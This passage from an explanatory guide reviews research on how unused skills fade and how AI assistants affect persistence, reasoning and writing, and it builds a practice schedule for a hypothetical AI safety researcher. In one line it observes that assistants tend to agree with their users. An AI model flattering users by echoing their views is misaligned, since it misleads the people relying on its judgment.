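If they are, promising to use the assistant less probably won't be enough, since the chess players also knew better. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a tempting AI can leave people worse off even if they never use it, because resisting it takes effort. That is a reason to log out for a whole practice session rather than decide again at every difficult step. Knowledge at Wharton also suggests a delay of perhaps 30 seconds before help appears, or a limit on requests per session, though the chess experiment didn't test either.

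These rules take time, so they make sense only for skills she has decided to keep. They can also wait. If the shop is overcharging customers right now, she should ask for the full fix, check it, put it online, and redo the repair by hand the next day.

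## How fast unused skills fade and how often to practice

The AI safety researcher wants to keep her skills in reading code and designing experiments, and to stay good enough at derivations to check them. She has to decide how often to practice each skill without the assistant. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how skills fade, though mostly in skills quite unlike hers. She can use their results to make a rough first guess at how long to leave between sessions, but she then has to test herself and adjust it.

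### What happens during a gap

*Skill decay* is the decline of a learned skill over a period of little or no use. To measure it, researchers train people, test them at the end of training, and test them again after days or months without further training. They usually report the change as an effect size, so a result of −1 means the average score dropped by one standard deviation.

The best-known summary is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and three colleagues. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, lists its results by length of gap:

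| Time without use | Average change | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | +0.02 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | −1.27 | 3 |

Skill loss rises unevenly over time in this meta-analysis, although people often summarize it as growing from almost nothing right after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year. The table shows a loss of a full standard deviation within a week, and a smaller loss after one to three months than after two weeks. People don't get better by waiting, so the likely reason is that studies that tested people after different gaps also used different tasks. Several studies had people memorize nonsense syllables, for example, which probably fade quickly.

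Tatel repeated the analysis with studies from the same period, but counted only skills that involve movement, such as performing CPR or putting a golf ball. Accuracy in these skills fell by only 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, but by 2.5 after more than a year.

Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a later and much larger meta-analysis, combines 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, again only for skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations per month without use, and speed by about 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after roughly 6.5 months, and half of the speed after roughly 13 months.

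The results behind these averages vary widely. In the dissertation's version of the analysis, the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between studies in accuracy and 5% in speed, so two skills left unused for the same six months can end up in very different states. The straight line also can't continue forever, because it would eventually put people below where they were before training.

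The true losses may also be larger than the averages show. In 378 of the 1,352 results that Tatel collected, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of these gaps lasted a week or less, but 122 were longer. One explanation is that people relearn during the test. If a golfer misses the first putt badly and then sinks the next nine, the average score hides the miss. The first attempt matters more in CPR, because the rescuer may not get a second. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) describes similar measurement problems and says that definitive answers about how much skill people retain "remain elusive".

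### Which skills fade faster

In the 1998 meta-analysis, performance declined by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also found more decay in tasks with greater cognitive demands. This is concerning for people who use AI assistants, because most of the work they hand over is cognitive. But no meta-analysis has measured how fast people forget how to debug a program or structure an argument.

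In Tatel's analysis, people tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones, although the pattern was clear only for some measures. They also kept their accuracy better on real-world skills than on laboratory tasks, by about 0.11 standard deviations per month. Both findings are mildly encouraging for someone who wants to stay able to read code.

How well people first learned the skill seems to matter, but it's hard to say how much. Psychologists call continuing to practice after reaching the target, such as one perfect attempt, *overlearning*. A 1992 meta-analysis found that overlearning improved retention by a moderate amount (d = 0.63). Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit in 1998, but 87% of the studies they reviewed didn't report enough information to tell.

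Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention*, tested 218 students on geography facts or word definitions. Students who had overlearned the material, meaning they kept studying it after they got it right, remembered far more after one week, but most of that advantage disappeared over the following weeks. If the same is true of skills, the researcher should stop practicing a skill soon after she gets it right and come back to it another day.

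In some of Tatel's studies, people had a few chances to use the skill during the gap, for instance on a simulator or in an earlier test. Their monthly loss of accuracy was smaller by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is a large part of the usual loss. There was no clear benefit for speed. This is the closest these meta-analyses come to evidence for a maintenance schedule, but it isn't proof that occasional practice works, because only a tenth of the accuracy results came from such studies and the studies also differed in other ways.

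### Why relearning is faster than learning

In some of the earliest studies of skill decay, researchers tested themselves. Swift practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Hill tested how quickly he could relearn typing after 25 years without practice, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. According to Tatel, people in these studies usually couldn't match their old performance at first, but they regained it faster than they had first reached it. The studies had very few subjects, and typing is simpler than most skills people now hand to AI.

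A common explanation is that a memory has two kinds of strength. *Storage strength* is how firmly someone has learned something, and *retrieval strength* is how easily they can recall it right now. Retrieval strength falls when they don't use the memory, but storage strength mostly survives. A researcher who hasn't done a derivation for six months may have no idea how to begin, but seeing the first line may bring back the rest, whereas a beginner would still have to learn every step after it.

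tianpan.co (2026), a blog on AI engineering, warns that engineers who have delegated their diagnostic work for two years will need roughly as long to recover "without deliberate practice". That may be true of people who simply wait for the skill to return through ordinary work. But the typing studies suggest that someone who once had the skill and now practices it can expect to recover much faster.

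Relearning a skill can even take less time than keeping it in practice. Suppose a skill takes 10 hours a year to maintain and 6 hours to relearn. Someone who needs it once every two years would spend 20 hours maintaining it or 6 hours relearning it, so they would do better to let it fade. This works only if they know in advance when they will need it. The researcher needs to notice errors in the assistant's derivations every week, and she can't relearn the skill just before an error appears because she doesn't know when that will be.

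### Two models of the loss

Two models published in 2026 offer decay rates that look precise enough to build a schedule on. Both are less precise than they look.

Krakauer, whose model of competence and tool use appeared earlier, fitted a curve to the results of the 1998 meta-analysis:

loss = A × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

A is the most a person will eventually lose, t is the number of days without use, and h is the *half-life*, the time it takes to lose half of A. The fitted half-lives were about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones.

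The curve assumes that loss grows smoothly, but the table above doesn't show that. If A is 1.4 standard deviations, a half-life of 48 days predicts a loss of about 0.1 after a week, and the physical curve predicts even less. But the average loss in the 1998 results was 1.0 for gaps of one to seven days. The ends of the curve are also weak, because the shortest and longest gaps have only three data points each. The 48-day estimate is therefore fine as a starting point for planning, but the half-life of a particular skill could easily be half or double that.

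Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people lose capability as they delegate more to AI. They took one reported decline from each of four fields and calculated a forgetting rate β from it:

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

| Case | Decline | Time | β | Time to lose half the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with an open chatbot | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
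| Doctors with AI-assisted colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | 35 weeks |
| Drivers with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month | 6 years |
| Pilots with autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

(The last column follows from β. Unlike Krakauer's half-life, it refers to half of the whole skill, not half of the eventual loss.)

Each rate was fitted to a single measured decline, so it would reproduce that decline whether or not the model is right. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such a fit has "zero degrees of freedom". A second measurement would test the model. For example, the colonoscopy rate predicts a 38% decline after 24 weeks, which researchers could check.

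Some of the declines are questionable too. The students in the Turkish trial were still learning the material, so their 17% shortfall compared with other students is closer to never-skilling than to decay. The 30% for GPS comes from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory, which doesn't show what percentage of the skill people lost. The pilots' 38% is the share who failed certain tasks, but the model uses it as the average pilot's loss of skill.

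Park and colleagues say that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but that figure compares a rate per session with a rate per month. In the same units, the doctors' rate is about 43 times the pilots'. So the four cases don't give the researcher a general rate to use.

A more substantial test of the model also exists, using school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits the scores well, but it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and nearly all of the period came before AI assistants. The paper acknowledges that the test can't establish cause.

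The paper's most alarming prediction is that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover the lost capability. This follows from the assumption that people with very little remaining skill learn extremely slowly. When the model gives people more capacity to relearn, which the paper describes as appropriate for individuals, recovery takes about a third as long. The typing studies also suggest that individuals recover fairly quickly.

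### What makes a practice session work

The experiments on spacing and retrieval practice described earlier mostly used short texts and word lists, but some evidence supports spacing for harder material. A meta-analysis of mathematics learning that Tips for Teachers summarizes found that spacing generally improves retention, and helps more with isolated concepts than with material within a course.

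For the researcher, this favors several short sessions over one long one, and trying each method from memory before rereading her notes on it. If she can't get started after a real attempt, she can look at the notes and then close them again.

She should also choose tasks that she expects to solve but isn't sure she can. In the chess experiment, AI help did harm mainly in positions that were hard but within reach, so she gains little from an unaided session on work she finds trivial. If she solves everything quickly for several sessions in a row, she should choose harder tasks, and if she keeps making no progress, easier ones.

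Finally, she needs to find out whether she was right. A programmer can run the code, and a researcher can test a derivation on a case with a known answer. An experimental design may have no such check, so she needs a colleague's criticism. She can also ask an assistant to criticize the design once she has finished it, since she will already have done the practice.

Challenging tasks and feedback are also central to *deliberate practice*, which is effortful work on specific weaknesses, usually through tasks a teacher has chosen. The psychologist Anders Ericsson made the idea famous. In 1993, he and two colleagues compared violin students at a music academy in Berlin. By the age of 18, the best had practiced alone for about 7,400 hours on average, the good ones for about 5,300, and those training as music teachers for about 3,400. The researchers argued that such differences in performance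 come largely from deliberate practice.

In 2014, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies and found a much smaller role for deliberate practice. It accounted for roughly a quarter of the differences in performance between people in games, about a fifth in music and sports, about 5% in education and around 1% in professions. Ericsson objected that many of these studies had counted practice that wasn't deliberate, such as hours without a teacher or clear feedback. That is a reasonable objection, particularly for the professions, where it's hard to say which hours at work count as practice.

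The dispute has limited relevance for someone trying to keep a skill, because it's about why some people are better than others. If everyone in an office practiced for exactly two hours a week, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, even if they would all get much worse without it. The meta-analysis is a good reason to doubt that enough hours will make anyone an expert, but it provides very little evidence about whether a few hours a month will stop a competent person from getting worse.

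### How long to leave between sessions

Under Krakauer's formula with a half-life of 48 days, about 10% of the eventual loss occurs during a 7-day gap and about 33% during a 28-day gap. The table shows how these figures change if the true half-life is 24 or 96 days.

| Gap between sessions | Half-life 24 days | Half-life 48 days | Half-life 96 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| 14 days | 33% | 18% | 10% |
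| 28 days | 55% | 33% | 18% |
| 84 days | 91% | 70% | 45% |

These are percentages of A, not of the whole skill. If A is 1.4 standard deviations, the 33% in the middle column means a drop of just under half a standard deviation.

The formula can also be used to find the longest allowable gap between sessions. If the researcher is willing to lose up to 20% of A before each session, she can wait up to about 0.32 times the half-life. That is roughly 8 days if the half-life is 24 days, 15 days if it is 48, and 31 days if it is 96. The plausible answers therefore range from once a week to once a month, depending mostly on the half-life chosen. DSTO's *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, an Australian defense study, likewise found that the way a training model represents learning and forgetting greatly influences its results.

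The calculation makes two assumptions that are probably wrong in opposite directions. It assumes one session restores everything she has lost, which is optimistic if the session is short or the skill has many parts. It also assumes she doesn't use the skill between sessions, which is too pessimistic for someone who reads some code every day, even with an assistant's help.

### A month of sessions

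Two weeks is a sensible first guess for most skills. The researcher's code-reading score fell between March and September, and she had also become slower, so she practices that skill every week for now. Her schedule for four weeks looks like this:

| Week | First session | Second session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading code, 45 minutes | Designing an experiment, 60 minutes | 1 h 45 min |
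| 2 | Reading code, 45 minutes | Checking a derivation, 45 minutes | 1 h 30 min |
| 3 | Reading code, 45 minutes | Designing an experiment, 60 minutes | 1 h 45 min |
| 4 | Reading code, 45 minutes | Checking a derivation, 45 minutes | 1 h 30 min |

That is 6.5 hours every four weeks, about 4% of her working time if she works 40 hours a week. Over a year it is about 85 hours, or just over two weeks of full-time work. If the half-life is really 24 days, she would need twice as many sessions for the same protection, or 13 hours every four weeks, while a half-life of 96 days would reduce that to a little over 3 hours.

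She can spend less extra time by practicing on real work. If she has to review a piece of code anyway and it would take 15 minutes with the assistant, a 45-minute unaided review adds only 30 minutes. Doing this every week would bring the total down to 5.5 hours. But real work isn't always at the right difficulty, and she shouldn't practice on anything where a mistake would do harm unless someone checks her work afterwards.

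At the start of each session, she should do one task without warming up and record the result separately. Otherwise, relearning during the session will hide what she had lost, as it did in the retention studies that averaged over a whole test. A single result is too noisy to act on, so she should look at four or five sessions together. If her first attempts are as good as her work at the end of the previous session, she can try leaving 50% longer between sessions. If they keep getting worse or slower, she should practice more often.

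The gaps between practice sessions may well get longer, because each successful session should make the skill fade a little more slowly. A skill that needs weekly practice in January might need it only monthly by summer. If her code reading recovers and she practices it only every two weeks, the total falls to 5 hours.

### Has anyone tested regular sessions without AI?

No one seems to have published a trial of whether regular AI-free sessions preserve the skills of working adults. Scientific American reports that researchers are still discussing how to preserve important expertise.

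Such a trial would be fairly simple to design. A company whose staff use assistants every day could randomly assign half of them to a weekly session without AI, then test everyone unaided after six months. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people in each group. The hard part would be making sure that the first group avoided AI during its sessions and that the second didn't start practicing on its own.

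Until someone runs that trial, advice about regular practice rests on indirect evidence. Unused skills fade, occasional use seems to slow this down, and spaced practice works well in other settings. A weekly hour without AI is therefore a reasonable habit, but nobody has shown that an hour is the right amount or a week the right interval.

It also depends on how many skills a person practices in that hour. An hour a week on one skill is more than the researcher's schedule gives to any of hers. If someone rotates through three skills, each gets a session every three weeks, and a 48-day half-life implies losing about 26% of A between sessions. Someone who spends the hour answering easy emails by hand is unlikely to preserve much skill.

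Another popular rule is to wait before using AI. The Slow AI, a newsletter, recommends working on any reasoning task for ten minutes first. In the economics trial described earlier, students who had to wait ten minutes for the tutor did no better than those who had it from the start. The students were learning a new text, though, so the rule might still help someone maintain a skill they already have.

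The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a proposal for medical trainees to first build competence without AI, then learn when to doubt AI, and only then use it under supervision. The people who proposed this say there is no direct evidence from medical training yet.

The reported benefit of a whole AI-free day each week is more impressive, but it comes from a simulation. Park and colleagues find that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability than doing none without it. On their scale from 0 to 1, capability ends up at 0.31 instead of 0.16, still well below the 0.5 they treat as resilient. Their simulated workers got above 0.5 only when they did 40% of tasks without AI, or two days a week.

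A day a week would take up to 32 hours of the researcher's time every four weeks, about five times as much as her own schedule. She would spend much of that time on things she had decided to let go, such as formatting references.

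## Practicing reasoning without AI

Designing experiments and checking derivations, two of the skills on the researcher's schedule, are mostly reasoning, which means working out what follows from what and noticing what doesn't. People can stop practicing reasoning without dropping any particular task, because an assistant can supply the conclusions while they do the rest of the work. Experiments suggest that people may give up sooner after losing access to an assistant, and that they often accept its wrong answers while using it.

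### Giving up after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the AI each problem and its solution, so anyone with the sidebar could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem.

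The second experiment was similar, but everyone first solved three easy problems without AI. In the third, people read two short texts and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. In one question, the first text suggests that "self-healing" concrete will lead to longer-lasting highway bridges. The second text points out that the healing seems to depend on slow reactions with seawater, so its author would find the first text too optimistic.

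| Final three problems, without AI | People | Solved after AI | Solved, no AI before | Skipped after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has the largest gap but is weak evidence. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could avoid being dropped by copying its answers. In all, they excluded 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The uneven exclusions could explain the whole gap in solving, since both groups would have averaged about 55% if everyone dropped had scored zero on the final problems.

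The second experiment fixed this by dropping people based on their pretest results, which removed about 12% of each group. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of a problem on a three-problem test. That gap was still larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.239). In the reading experiment, both differences were clear.

### What the gap could mean

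Skipping explains at most about half of the gap in solve rates in each experiment. In the reading experiment, for example, the AI group's skip rate was 7 percentage points higher and its solve rate was 13 points lower. Even if the group had solved all the extra questions it skipped, a gap of 6 points would remain.

Practice may explain much of the rest, at least for fractions. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand and had seen the solution after each mistake. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat. In the second experiment, the researchers also encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and the AI group to use the AI. Five reading questions give much less practice, so a loss of effort is a more likely explanation for the reading results.

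People also earned the same amount however many problems they solved, so they could skip problems and finish sooner without losing pay. This doesn't explain why the AI group skipped more, since both groups were paid the same way. But people might not give up as easily at work, where an unsolved problem has consequences.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't measure either.

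At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it:

| Use of AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so the results can't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. The 37 people who ignored the AI worked without it, as the control group did, yet solved 12 percentage points more of the test problems. AI help can't explain that difference, so it probably comes from the kind of people they were, or from chance in such a small group. The people who asked for answers did 12 points worse than the control group, and part of that gap could have the same causes. All four groups did about equally well on the pretest, but three easy problems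 can't reveal small differences in skill.

In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues and two studies in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who kept thinking while they had AI did better afterwards. But they too had chosen how to use it, so the thinking itself may not explain their better results.

### From fifteen minutes to several years

Each of Liu's experiments took about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after participants lost access to the AI. Someone annoyed at losing a tool may be over it an hour later. Liu and colleagues worry that small losses could build up over years of daily use, but their experiments can't show whether that happens or whether people adapt.

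Most longer studies can't separate the effect of AI from other causes as well as an experiment can. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from a math learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out and concluded that AI reduced both study time and learning. Neither study assigned AI use at random.

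*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) randomized access to AI in a course on mathematical proofs. Students with earlier access scored higher on homework, but did not differ significantly from the other students on a later midterm without AI. So students don't always lose skill after using AI, even in a subject that is almost entirely reasoning.

### Accepting a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people accept wrong answers from an AI. They used seven questions for which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

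In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions, and two thirds of them could consult ChatGPT. For each question, the researchers secretly made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People without AI got 45.8% right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to AI also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

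Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses the AI but stays in charge of the reasoning. However, they couldn't see how much scrutiny anyone applied, so they counted following a wrong answer as surrender even if the person had read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

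The 80% figure also overstates the AI's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own, and people without AI got 54% of the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Following the AI could still be reasonable, as Shaw and Nave point out. Access to the AI raised scores by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered them by about 14 when it was wrong, so access would improve scores overall as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. Current assistants do far better than that on most questions of this kind. Following the AI is a greater problem for someone like the researcher, who is supposed to catch the errors that remain.

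In another of their experiments, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people without pay or feedback. The experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback, and the feedback also showed people that the AI was unreliable. But someone practicing can have both a small stake and feedback by writing down an answer and scoring it later.

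People may also lose the habit of admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial reason to be accurate.

### An exercise for everyday questions

The following exercise takes 10 to 15 minutes. It works best on questions whose answers she will eventually find out.

1. **Write down a view and a confidence level before asking.** For example: "Our monitor misses more sabotage in long files than in short ones, 70%." If she has no idea, she writes "I don't know" and what evidence would settle it.
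2. **Estimate before calculating.** Suppose she wants people to read 2% of 12,000 agent transcripts, at three minutes each. One percent is 120, so 2% is 240, and that takes about 700 minutes, or 12 hours. If the assistant's spreadsheet says 120 hours, she knows to look for a misplaced zero.
3. **Argue the opposite side unaided.** She writes the two best reasons why she might be wrong, then changes her confidence if they are good ones.
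4. **Ask the assistant, then compare.** She leaves her own view out of the question, because assistants tend to agree with their users. Where the two answers differ, she checks a source or runs a test instead of asking the assistant who is right.

Once she knows the answers, she can score her confidence with a formula called the *Brier score*:

score = (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. A view she held with 70% confidence scores 0.09 if it was right and 0.49 if it was wrong, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so if her average is above 0.25, she would have done better by always saying 50%. As with her code-reading tests, she needs a lot of answers before the average means much.

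She should also record each time she changes her mind because of the assistant, and whether the change was an improvement. If she usually changes from a right answer to a wrong one, she is giving in too easily. If she almost never changes her mind, even when the assistant is right, she is too stubborn.

No one seems to have tested whether this exercise preserves people's reasoning. The closest evidence is about overreliance, or accepting an AI's bad advice. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which measures such as making people wait for the AI's output reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did.

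### An example: does the survey support the headline?

Suppose the researcher sees the headline "AI is making office workers worse at critical thinking" on an article about Lee and colleagues' survey. Before she asks an assistant whether it's true, she reads the survey's abstract. The survey covered 319 people who use AI at work and 936 tasks they had done with it. She writes down that the survey doesn't show what the headline claims, and that she is 70% confident in this answer.

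Next she guesses that people reported less mental effort with AI in about half of the examples. The actual figure ranged from 55% for evaluating ideas to 79% for understanding and organizing them. Her guess was too low, which counts slightly in favor of the headline.

She also sees that confidence in the AI has an effect of −0.69, in log odds, on whether people reported thinking critically. She remembers that the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so each extra point of confidence on the five-point scale roughly halves the odds. People reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. Halving that gives 0.7 to 1, or about 42%, which is a large drop for one point of confidence.

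In a study of 319 people, participants put in less effort when they used AI, and they thought least where they trusted it most. Unused skills fade. Only 13 participants mentioned improving their skills as a reason to think critically, while 116 mentioned avoiding bad outcomes, so most of them probably weren't trying to stay in practice.

Then she works out what evidence the headline would need. Someone would have to measure how well these workers think and show that AI had made them worse at it. The survey did neither. It asked people once, and everyone in it used AI at least weekly. Less effort could also mean that the AI supported the same amount of thinking or, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, that people confused an easier task with less critical thinking. The link with confidence could also arise because, on an easy task, people both trust the AI and see little need to think hard.

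She raises her confidence to 90% and writes a headline that the survey does support: "Workers who trust AI more with a task report less critical thinking." She gives the paper and the original headline to an assistant only after she has written her own.

Suppose the assistant replies that the headline goes too far, that 72% of respondents were under 35, and that their critical thinking declined during the study. She had missed the point about age, which is a good reason not to generalize to all office workers. The claim about a decline is wrong because the survey didn't follow anyone over time, which she can confirm in the methods section. If she had started with the assistant's answer, she might have accepted both points.

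### Is distrust enough?

One person on an internet forum described a rule of opening a blank document and thinking deliberately whenever you are about to send a question to an AI model. The document should list at least three current goals and at least three possible next steps. Some people think a routine like this is unnecessary.

Another person replied that they usually work out their own answer before sending the question or reading the response, and treat the model as a second opinion. They do this because models can be wrong in subtle ways, and they think an accurate level of distrust is enough to keep people thinking. They make an exception for well-established facts, which they would otherwise just have read on a website.

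Distrust becomes less justified as models improve. The person with the document rule already expected models to get much routine code right, and could easily check it. If an assistant is right 98 times out of 100, distrust gives the researcher little reason to work out her own answer first, and the survey result about confidence suggests that many people would stop doing so. A rule about when to think doesn't depend on distrust, so it still works with a very accurate assistant.

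She may not notice when she stops following the rule. *PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection questionnaire, asks how often people turn to AI for a complex problem before they have spent meaningful time framing it themselves. She could answer that question once a month, ideally by checking her record of written views, which would be better evidence than her memory.

Short exercises may not preserve the ability to think about one problem for a long time. In *How to keep thinking*, Goedecke (2026) describes software work with AI as a series of quick judgments about the output of several agents, which takes skill but leaves little time for slow reflection. Goedecke's remedy is to read dense non-fiction books and then write about them without AI, because finding the words forces a person to work out what they think.

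## Practicing writing without AI

People often find out what they think by writing it down. A researcher who asks an assistant to draft her results section may only want to save typing, but she can also end up skipping deciding what the results mean.

*Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth's essay in The Transmitter, gives the example of a scientist writing the aims page of a grant proposal. The plan had seemed sound, but on the page the logic keeps failing, and each fix breaks something else. After an hour, the scientist realizes that the problem is in the thinking, not the wording. One theory is that writers' understanding is often implicit, so they can't examine it until they put it into definite statements. Decades of research have also found that students learn more by writing about material than by just studying it.

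### What each kind of help removes

Writing has at least four parts, and different requests hand over different ones.

| Part | What the writer does | A request that hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the claim | Decides what the evidence shows | "What are the main findings here?" |
| Ordering | Decides what the reader needs first | "Turn my notes into an outline." |
| Wording | Puts each step into sentences | "Write this up from my outline." |
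| Correcting | Fixes spelling, grammar and consistency | "Proofread this." |

Asking for a finished text hands over all four.

The parts overlap more than they appear to in the table. Requarth's scientist already had a claim and found the flaw only while trying to put the claim into words. Someone who writes an outline and has AI turn it into prose could miss the same flaw, because fluent sentences can hide a gap between two points. Correcting is the safest part to hand over, but an assistant asked to "polish this" may do more than correct. Changing "the monitor missed more sabotage in long files" to "long files confuse the monitor", for example, turns an observation into a claim about the cause.

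The work itself may also suffer, and strong writers may be affected most. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns managers that giving people a passive role in early creative tasks can lower both the quality of the work and their satisfaction with it.

### A brain study and its critics

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of writing with AI. Over four months, the researchers had 54 people write essays in three groups of 18, using ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tools. Everyone kept the same condition for three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 people switched, either from ChatGPT to no tools or from no tools to ChatGPT.

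Participants wore electrodes on their scalps while they wrote. The researchers used the recordings to calculate *connectivity*, a statistical measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes are linked. It was strongest in the group with no tools, weaker in the search engine group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing. In the fourth session, the people who had given up ChatGPT showed reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency ranges. Kosmyna and colleagues saw this as a sign of "under-engagement", and they call the accumulated harm from relying on AI "cognitive debt".

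In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that it needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual standard of 80% would still require about 100. The study's researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data, which makes false positives more likely, and did not make clear how they had corrected for this.

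The fourth session is the weakest part of the study. The results section reports that people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than those who had just started using it, but the discussion reports the opposite. The people who had given up ChatGPT were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, so they had less practice at it than the group with no tools. That gap in practice could produce a difference in brain activity even if ChatGPT had done them no harm.

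Reduced connectivity shows, at most, that people's brains worked differently while they wrote with ChatGPT, as expected, since prompting and choosing text is a different task from composing it. It doesn't show brain damage or a lost ability to write, or even that people were less engaged, because connectivity can also vary with attention or strategy. To show a loss of skill, the researchers would have had to test enough people's unaided writing before and after a period of using AI.

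The quoting result is easier to interpret, because people remember sentences better when they have composed them. The search engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group with no tools, so looking things up doesn't seem to have hurt their recall. But being able to quote a sentence doesn't show that someone understands the argument. The researchers also acknowledge on the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website that they didn't separate the essay task into stages such as generating ideas and writing, so the study can't show which stage matters most.

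### How people write afterwards

*Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested how practicing with an AI tool affects people's ability to write cover letters without it. People who practiced with the tool made less effort but wrote better letters in later unaided tests than people who had practiced with web search or received feedback from human editors. Just seeing a letter that AI had revised helped as much as using the tool. When people were asked, before these tests, to predict how practicing with the tool would affect others, they expected it to impair learning.

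This resembles the research on worked examples. Cover letters follow a fairly standard form, so a beginner can learn a lot from one good example. It is less clear that an example would help a researcher interpret her own data.

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tried to keep people involved in deciding what to claim and in what order. In their experiment, 297 workers each wrote two briefs with AI. Before the AI drafted the first brief, some of them had to specify their goals and break the task into parts. They wrote better briefs than the others, including on the second brief, when these steps were no longer required. There was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later, but they found the AI less helpful and the work more demanding. Everyone had AI for both briefs,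 so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone became better at writing without it.

Kewenig and colleagues also describe a study in which some students had to generate ideas before consulting AI. These students had no immediate advantage but gained the most on a later task without AI. The gain may come from having to produce something, since the economics students, who only had to read while they waited for the tutor, didn't benefit from the wait.

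Using AI may also make unaided writing less appealing. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments by Suqing Wu and four colleagues, in which 3,500 people did tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Those who used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second alone reported an 11% drop in motivation and a 20% rise in boredom. These results measure feelings rather than skill, but someone who finds unaided writing dull will probably do less of it. It may help to do the unaided writing before a day's work with the assistant.

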